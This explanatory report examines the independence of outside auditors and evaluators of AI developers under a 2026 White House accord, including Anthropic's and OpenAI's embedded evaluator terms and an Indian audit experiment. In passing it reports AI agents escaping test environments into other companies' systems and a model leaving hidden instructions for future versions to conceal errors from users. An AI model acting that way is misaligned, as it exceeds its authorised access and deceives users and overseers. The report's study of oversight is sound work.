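# How Bodies That Review AI Developers Are Chosen and Kept Independent

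## What it means for a review body to be independent

A developer, meaning a company that trains and releases AI models, normally tests those models itself. A review body is any person, firm, board or agency outside the developer's management that also checks the models or the company's safety practices. On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump, promising that their companies would accept outside review. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence.) Anthropic had already described four cases in which its Claude models, running in test environments, got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

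The Accord fits on one page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including the four layers of control that each company is to put in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text singles out cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not hack into technical systems.
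2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any faults.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

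The signatories did not define "independent" in the Accord's third layer. According to the National Law Review, the Accord also lacks auditor qualifications, testing methods, reporting requirements, provisions for publishing results, and any role for the government in selecting or approving the auditor. It sets no penalties and is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not create a common auditor for all six companies.

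So the text leaves open who selects the auditor, who pays it and who can dismiss it. These questions were partly answered on 3 December 2026, when administration officials met the signatories to set dates. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026. Their board committees are to aim for a first review of compliance by 31 January 2027. Whoever hires an auditor usually negotiates the fee and can end the contract, though a company could leave those decisions to its board committee.

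Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a possible worst case of such an arrangement, in which a developer hires a firm that helped design the controls under review, agrees a narrow scope with it and receives a favourable report. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but nothing in the Accord would prevent the case she describes. The gap already existed in 2023, when the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. The Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that some of these called for third-party oversight without any detail on who would do the auditing.

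### Evaluating, auditing and deciding

The words "auditor or evaluator" cover two different jobs, and neither is the job of deciding what happens next.

Evaluating a model means measuring what it can do and how it behaves. Governments do some of this. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that give it access to their new models before release (The Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*, 2026). An audit also examines the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest treatment of auditing so far. It covers "frontier" developers, whose models are at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, and describes an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims that assures others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation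 meets a standard.

The paper's sample conclusions show how an evaluator's findings differ from an auditor's. An evaluator might report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An auditor might report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. A model may do well in an evaluation even though the company guards it so poorly that a thief could copy it, or staff use a more dangerous model internally that no outsider has seen.

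Under the Accord, the company keeps the separate power to decide whether to release a model. The board committee must see that problems get fixed, but the Accord has no rule on what the committee must do when the auditor reports a serious one. Some schemes deliberately separate assessment from judgment. In the Global Network Initiative, through which technology companies commit to principles on free expression and privacy, independent assessors examine each company, but the Initiative's board and accountability committee determine whether the company is making a good-faith effort. In such a scheme, both the assessors and the people who receive their report need to be independent, since an honest assessor achieves little if those people are beholden to the company.

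### Five points of comparison

Bodies as different as an audit firm and an upper house of parliament can be compared on five points. A body can fail on any one of them without failing on the others, as the invented cases in the last column show.

| Point | Question | A failure while the other four hold |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who decides who sits on the body, or which organisation does the review? | The developer picks the most lenient firm on the market, which then enjoys every protection. |
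| Money | Who pays, and what else does the reviewer earn from the same source? | A regulator names the auditor, but the auditor's consulting arm earns ten times the audit fee from the developer. |
| Removal | Who can dismiss the reviewer, end its contract or decline to renew it? | A public fund pays a well-chosen panel, and the developer ends its mandate a week after the first critical report. |
| Access and publication | Who controls what the reviewer sees and what outsiders read? | The panel can order repairs, but the developer edits every report before the public sees it. |
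| Power to compel | What can the body force the developer to do? | The body sees everything and publishes a warning, and the developer releases the model the next morning. |

Access and the power to compel overlap somewhat. A developer may give a reviewer access voluntarily, and nobody notices that the reviewer has no power to compel it until the developer stops cooperating. This power can also be partial. A body may be able to demand documents but not interviews, or to order a developer to fix a problem but not to delay a release.

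The Accord does little to make the auditor independent. The company appoints the auditor and presumably pays it. The Accord leaves open how the auditor can be removed and whether its reports are published. The auditor cannot compel the company to do anything, and it reports to a committee of the company's own board.

Insulation refers to rules that stop the reviewed party, or a government, from rewarding or punishing a reviewer for its findings. Such rules include fixed terms of office, a budget that the reviewed party cannot cut, and staggered terms, which end at different times so that no one can replace the whole body at once. Suppose a board has five members with five-year terms, and one seat falls vacant each year. A new president or chief executive who fills the vacancies will not have appointed a majority until the third. This delay offers no protection if the same person can dismiss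 sitting members at will. Insulation also protects bad appointments as firmly as good ones, so the harder it is to remove reviewers, the more it matters who appoints them.

### Capture, and the shortage of outsiders

A review body is captured when it serves the interests of those it is meant to check, which can happen without bribery. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract may soften a finding without being asked, and a reviewer who spent years among the people under review may find their explanations convincing. Brundage and colleagues read the failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

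The risk is unusually hard to avoid in AI because the people who know enough to review a developer have often worked for one, taken money from one or depended on one for access. Many experts on frontier models hold shares in the companies that build them, and because several of those companies are private, former employees cannot easily sell at short notice. In a survey of practice as of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. A few had early or privileged access, generally under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and participation was voluntary for the developer. These evaluators have to think about whether the developer will invite them back, as do embedded evaluators, which are outside teams with continuing access close to that of an employee.

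The paper's author list gives an idea of how small the field is. Three authors come from METR, a non-profit that reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. Others come from UL Solutions, a product-testing company, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has its own certification standard for AI. They probably know the subject as well as anyone, but some of their employers stand to gain if auditing grows.

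Excluding everyone with a connection to AI developers could leave too few people to do the work, and reviewers without inside knowledge have to take more of what a developer tells them on trust. The practical question is which connections should disqualify a person and which only need to be disclosed.

### Independence from the government

A review body made up of public officials can have no ties to a developer and still not be free to report what it finds, because governments have their own reasons to want a particular answer. A government might press its reviewers to be lenient with a company it regards as a national asset, or harsh with one that has fallen out of favour.

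The American arrangements of 2026 give some grounds for both worries. The pre-release testing agreements date from the Biden years, and officials renegotiated them under Trump, so the terms of review can evidently change with the administration. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) names its leaders, all serving officials, including the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The officials who must report on AI's risks are also charged with ensuring that America continues to lead the world in AI. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*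 notes that he named no members and did not specify how it would operate. No one can tell whether the committee would be independent of the White House without knowing who could dismiss its members.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the pace of the industry, and that leaving audits to private bodies avoids concentrating all power over AI oversight in one institution. Public authorities would set minimum requirements for independence and competence, accredit or supervise the auditors, and punish negligent or misleading work. At the highest level of scrutiny, they think direct government involvement is probably necessary for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. This makes the government the main safeguard against capture by developers,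 but its power over auditors' licences could also let it put pressure on them.

### The criteria in *Frontier AI Auditing*

The paper requires, at a minimum, that auditors be third parties, free from commercial or political influence. Non-profits, specialist companies, law and accounting firms and government entities can qualify, but a company's internal audit department cannot, however separate it is from the product teams. The second layer of the Accord provides no independent assurance by this test, and the third provides it only if the auditor meets further conditions.

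Several of these concern money. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company under audit and should disclose indirect interests, such as those held through an index fund; other team members should disclose any shares they own. An audit firm should keep auditing separate from consulting, and no single client should account for a material part of its revenue. Other fields typically set that limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. The paper suggests that frontier AI may have too few companies for either figure to work. A firm that audited all six signatories of the Accord for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get about 17 per cent of its revenue from each, which exceeds both limits.

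People who move from an auditor to a developer, or the reverse, should observe a cooling-off period. If a long period would exclude too many experts, the paper would let a developer's recent employee work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, but not lead the audit. The paper acknowledges that the subcontractor might then do the real work while the lead auditor leads in name only. It suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

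Other safeguards concern the terms of the engagement. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a favourable auditor. Auditors should choose their own methods and run sensitive tests where the developer can't watch or interfere. The developer may correct factual errors in a draft, with its objections recorded, but if it refuses access without good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. Boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. The paper also proposes an oversight board that could inspect audits and revoke auditors' credentials, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of listed American companies.

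An auditor's fee must never depend on the result of the audit. Brundage and colleagues think this rule is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. They want research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026.

The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), requiring more independence the more confidence an audit is meant to give. An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks, relies heavily on the company's own statements, and requires only ordinary disclosure of conflicts. AAL-2 takes months and adds cooling-off periods, a range of clients and disclosed contract terms. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. AAL-4, which should catch even determined deception, calls for several independently selected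 teams with no shared dependencies.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and it describes the two higher levels as not yet feasible. The firm ban on payment by the developer therefore applies only to audits that nobody can yet perform. This seems odd, because AAL-3 is mostly waiting on technical work, such as continuous monitoring and reliable records of how a company uses its computing power, and none of this has to be ready before someone other than the developer pays the auditor. The paper roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which a public fund or a levy on developers could cover now.

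## Evaluators chosen by the developer: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

For now, developers choose their own reviewers. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let some of those reviewers work inside their companies as embedded evaluators. Two months earlier, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) left the test environment of a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

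Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his pledge on 12 September in an essay that urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. He said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the pledge and offered "employee-like access". Within days, Reuters reported, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence". The two companies had therefore offered outsiders an employee's access along with the freedom to publish what they found, although ordinary employees may publish very little of what they see.

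OpenAI soon attached conditions. On 22 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published four areas and seven principles for assessors to work to, including time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. OpenAI also wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before testing began. Such an agreement is a sensible way to plan a project, but it also lets a developer keep an awkward subject out of an assessment without editing the report.

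### The negotiations over publication

Two people whom Reuters did not name said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, which was more control than the companies' pledges suggested. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets but make evaluators somewhat less independent. Evaluators would struggle to follow a sensitive lead while a company employee watched, and an evaluation firm that may serve only one developer at a time has more to lose by upsetting it.

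Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the reviewers learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

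Much of the original story holds up despite these replies. Anthropic confirmed that it would approve what newcomers publish. OpenAI's distinction between approving a text and redacting it depends on how much counts as confidential, and nearly everything an embedded team sees is non-public. Reuters also saw a contract of the kind developers already use with evaluators. Such contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on firms they work with, but an evaluator differs from most of those firms because outsiders rely on its report.

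### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its first arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had chosen METR, the non-profit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit; and the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic was also in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

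Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out:

- Tier one evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio starts here, with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Tier two evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public.
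- Tier three evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those in tier two. METR is in this tier.

Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters gives no end date for their stay. In a 2025 pilot review, METR worked from existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, so Anthropic largely decided what METR saw. The embedded team can look for itself, and Anthropic encourages staff to share information with it as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

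Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when an assessment requires it. For the same reason, the team works separately, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work.

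Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only within narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it finds a redaction excessive, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. As written, these terms come close to what Amodei promised.

SecureBio's position is much weaker. Anthropic must approve its review before publication, and has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once the review is done. Because the company under review will judge SecureBio's work, a reviewer that wants these benefits has a motive to be gentle, even if Anthropic only wants to see whether a new partner is competent and discreet.

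Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. The company concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them.

### METR's reports of November

METR's reports of 5 November show how redaction can work in practice. They came from an older project, which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described as separate from the embedded evaluators. Anthropic had invited METR to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October.

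METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Progress on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) over the past year had been about the same as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that the researchers could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether findings depended on them, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could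 and could not discuss.

Such a table shows readers which evidence is missing, but they still cannot check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly. This matters here because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team had some disagreements. Readers who might have weighed the same data differently cannot do so and must decide how far to trust METR.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he argued that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that METR was worried about. His argument is serious, but the commercial and safety reasons justify the same cuts, and the company that profits from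 secrecy decides where to make them. A cleared third party, such as the oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose, could read the full version and say whether the cuts were fair.

The embedded team's contract is better than this one because it lets Anthropic redact only narrow categories of information. But Anthropic counts information about training and computing power as commercially sensitive, and much of what METR most needs to cite may concern those subjects.

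### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and agreed different terms with each. The table draws on *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (Infobae, 2026), *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for good results.

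| Assessor | What it examines | Access and its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; only agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what OpenAI's own tests missed; separately, how well OpenAI's monitoring works | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records for that run; METR sets its own priorities within it; scope of the monitoring assessment still under discussion in November |
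| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are sufficient; in 2027, how OpenAI uses the results to decide on a release | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", not further defined; its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.) Approving individuals gives a developer more control than choosing a firm does, because the developer can pick a respected organisation and still reject the person it finds most troublesome.

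In October, METR proposed a broad assessment of the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do, in which it would have nearly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope the two agreed on was "less expansive". METR can still choose what to look for in the training run and how, so it could find something that OpenAI did not expect.

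Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and will help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs. This role is hard to describe as review. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and he welcomes it as such. The work may well make the models safer, but a firm that helps build the controls is badly placed to judge them afterwards.

### Apollo's terms

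Apollo's agreement has the most detailed public terms of the four. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards, that hard testing does not provoke them to do so, that models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The concern is plausible because UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from the user.

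Apollo will receive relevant code and training data, the results of reinforcement learning runs with any available reasoning traces, and the ability to query checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo cannot easily enforce that promise, since it would have to guess what a withheld file contains before disputing the stated reason.

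OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee worried about a colleague's or manager's work would therefore find it hard to raise the concern with Apollo in confidence. This restriction shows why METR asked for private staff interviews in its October proposal.

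Apollo also may not publish information from these conversations on an employee's word alone. Either OpenAI must formally attest that the information is correct, or Apollo must establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but again not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

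Suppose an engineer on the approved list mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for part of a training run. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to this, and OpenAI declines. If the run falls within the agreed models and period, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring logs. If it finds the gap, it can report that monitoring was incomplete, though OpenAI may require it to remove the log entries that prove this. If the run falls outside the agreed period, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused an attestation and that this weakens one of Apollo's conclusions, so the public would not learn that the monitoring system had been off.

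Requiring attestation lets the company under review control which employee statements about it are reported. The requirement has a reasonable purpose, since employees misremember things and pass on rumours, and a reviewer that published these would soon lose its credibility. But Apollo could address that concern by asking a second employee or by reporting the statement as unconfirmed.

The right to explain redactions works only if somebody reacts. A company has a reason to redact sparingly if it knows that journalists, investors or legislators will ask about gaps. If every report has dozens of gaps and the same explanation about trade secrets, readers will probably stop asking.

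### The missing Slack account and three dismissals

AI safety researchers quickly compared the November terms with Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Reviewers can only request documents they know exist, and in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, Von Arx explains that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

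Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, responded to such complaints by saying that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use. OpenAI told NPR in a statement that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can follow a set process to obtain statements about things they have learned informally.

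OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety, who said afterwards that they worried the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical point of contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors really had employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". In his view, Altman's promise had been an overstatement that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly.

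NPR does not report why OpenAI dismissed the three, and its account contains no evidence that the company was punishing them for helping evaluators. Their departure may still affect the scheme, because an outside team depends on employees who know where the records are and are willing to point out what is missing. Whatever the reason for Korbak's dismissal, colleagues who saw him leave may become more careful about what they volunteer.

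### Payment, jobs and investments

METR is funded by donations and states on its website that it accepts no compensation for assessing risk. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they benefit it beyond the assessment at hand. Still, an organisation that can turn down a developer's money is in a stronger position than one that needs it. News reports on the two schemes do not mention what fees, if any, the other evaluators receive, so readers cannot judge from them how financially dependent those evaluators are on the developers.

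Anthropic's criteria require that an evaluator hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to meet the second requirement easily. But it already has other business with Anthropic, and a consultancy that earns money from a developer's products has a reason to want those products to look safe. Anthropic's criteria do not address this conflict. Brundage and colleagues recommend separating auditing from consulting, which would address it.

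Goodfire has ties to both companies. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. He reasonably takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives. But a reviewer that has discussed a sale with the company it reviews knows that the company might raise the idea again.

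Several evaluators have written a common standard on these matters, called AEF-1, through their joint body, the AI Evaluator Forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several loopholes in it. Its check on evaluation staff covers only those who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses people who have just left, former consultants and people with a job offer pending. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. AEF-1 also bars the developer under review from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar the developer's rivals from doing so. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

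Some of Bak-Coleman's examples involve the organisations now inside the two companies. One evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the AEF-1 checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the team was working there. A METR report that covered OpenAI credited a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR, and the checklist did not mention his old job. Bak-Coleman also traces broader ties between the forum's members and the AI industry through billionaire donors, their foundations and staff who move between the two. He concludes that the standard makes plainly captured evaluations look independent.

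The loopholes are real and mostly easy to close. Adding a question about the past four years and current job talks would take a few lines. These examples do not prove capture, which is a stronger charge. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR had told its readers about them. But disclosure is a weak remedy when those readers cannot see most of the evidence either, and the evaluator could have stepped aside.

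METR's reviews of Anthropic have been mixed, and they include criticisms that a captured reviewer would be unlikely to make. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access later that year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

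The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is less reassuring. METR worked on it with Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. OpenAI first allowed the researchers two days on site, then extended this to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

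OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, Reuters reported. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Their own account is unusually direct evidence of how voluntary access affects reviewers. They took no fee and OpenAI did not need to threaten them, but they were still concerned about future invitations, perhaps to other evaluators.

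In September, evaluators jointly set out minimum conditions in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. According to Reuters, they called for independent control of findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. METR's agreement with Anthropic meets much of the first two demands. Retaliation is harder to rule out by contract, because a developer can punish a reviewer by letting the agreement lapse without giving a reason.

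### Whether limited access is worth having

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. She argued that without standards, developers have leverage over what gets reported. On this view, a developer's power to withhold the next contract matters more than the details of the contracts themselves, and even Anthropic's generous terms for METR depend on Anthropic's continued goodwill.

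Defenders of the agreements can accept all of this and still ask what alternatives exist. Evaluators have complained for years that they depend on invitations from developers. In the discussion under *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a member of SecureBio wanted the US government to mandate access for organisations like his, because otherwise each developer could decide whether to grant it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* similarly called for formal arrangements and access commitments, and described METR's early work with developers as informal pilots. METR now has such commitments from Anthropic, though they are not backed by law.

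The voluntary work has also given the public information it would not otherwise have. METR needed access to Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's progress had doubled in speed, and a redacted estimate from outsiders is better than a company's unchecked word. Mowshowitz is glad that credible organisations are doing useful investigations at OpenAI when nobody forced the company to let them in, but he insists that the result falls short of what Altman promised.

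The defence is strongest if the agreements lead to something firmer rather than replacing binding rules. OpenAI is already treating its pilot as more than an experiment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. It also hopes the pilot will help establish best practices for the industry. If other developers copy the pilot's terms, approved interviewees and company attestation could become normal features of independent assessments before any legislature or regulator has considered them.

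## What happens when the audited firm picks and pays its auditor

Private auditors checked factories, town budgets and company accounts long before anyone thought of auditing AI developers. In most of these fields, the audited party chose and paid the auditor. Researchers have measured how this affects the auditors' findings, and in the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists also changed the arrangement and measured the effect.

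### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat set up India's first system of third-party environmental audits in 1996. Certain industrial plants had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor, agreed the fee and could hire someone else the following year. The Board came to doubt the reports and turned to outside researchers in 2009, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. (J-PAL is a network of economists who run randomised trials, and all four researchers belong to it.)

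Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe the two-year experiment that followed. The sample consisted of 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, as their companion report *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* sets out. The researchers picked 233 of these at random for a new system, and the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

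- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians revisited some of the plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59 per cent, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). In 29 per cent of reports, the auditor falsely put pollution below the legal limit, and the false readings tended to fall just under it. Faulty instruments would have produced errors in both directions, so the auditors were probably writing down whatever number let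 the plant pass.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to submit a false reading. If that reduction applies to the 29 per cent, about 6 per cent of reports were still false. The plants then cut their emissions of air and water pollutants by 28 per cent, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the drop. The experiment had not changed the pollution limits, so the plants apparently cleaned up because the regulator was now likely to learn what they emitted.

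The design cannot fully separate the effects of the four changes, because each plant in the new system got all four. Auditors may have become honest because they no longer had to please the plant, or because they feared the repeat visits. Accuracy pay started a year later than the rest, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect, since by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the checks were real. The central pool itself changed both who paid auditors and how much, since its fee was high enough to cover proper sampling and plants had often paid less than that. Testing every combination would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, probably too few per group to give clear answers.

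### When honesty pays

A simple calculation suggests what each change might contribute. Suppose an auditor has found something seriously wrong. An honest report loses the client with probability *p*, and with it a yearly fee *F* for the *n* further years the auditor expected to keep the work. On average, honesty therefore costs *p* × *n* × *F*. A false report keeps the client, but with probability *q* someone exposes it, and the auditor loses *L* in fines, lawsuits and reputation. On average, lying costs *q* × *L*. For an auditor who cares only about money, honesty pays when

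*q* × *L* > *p* × *n* × *F*.

In this example, an auditor charges $500,000, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic audit of a frontier developer. The auditor expects six more years of work, with an even chance of losing it all after a critical report. Exposure would cost the auditor $10 million and has a 5 per cent chance of happening. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other rows change one assumption at a time.

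| Arrangement | Average cost of honesty | Average cost of lying | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client chooses the auditor | 0.5 × 6 × $500,000 = $1.5 million | 0.05 × $10 million = $0.5 million | Lying, by $1 million |
| The client chooses, but repeat checks raise the chance of exposure to 20 per cent | $1.5 million | 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million | Honesty, by $0.5 million |
| The client chooses, but the auditor must leave after two more years | 0.5 × 2 × $500,000 = $0.5 million | $0.5 million | Neither |
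| Random assignment | $0 | $0.5 million | Honesty, by $0.5 million |

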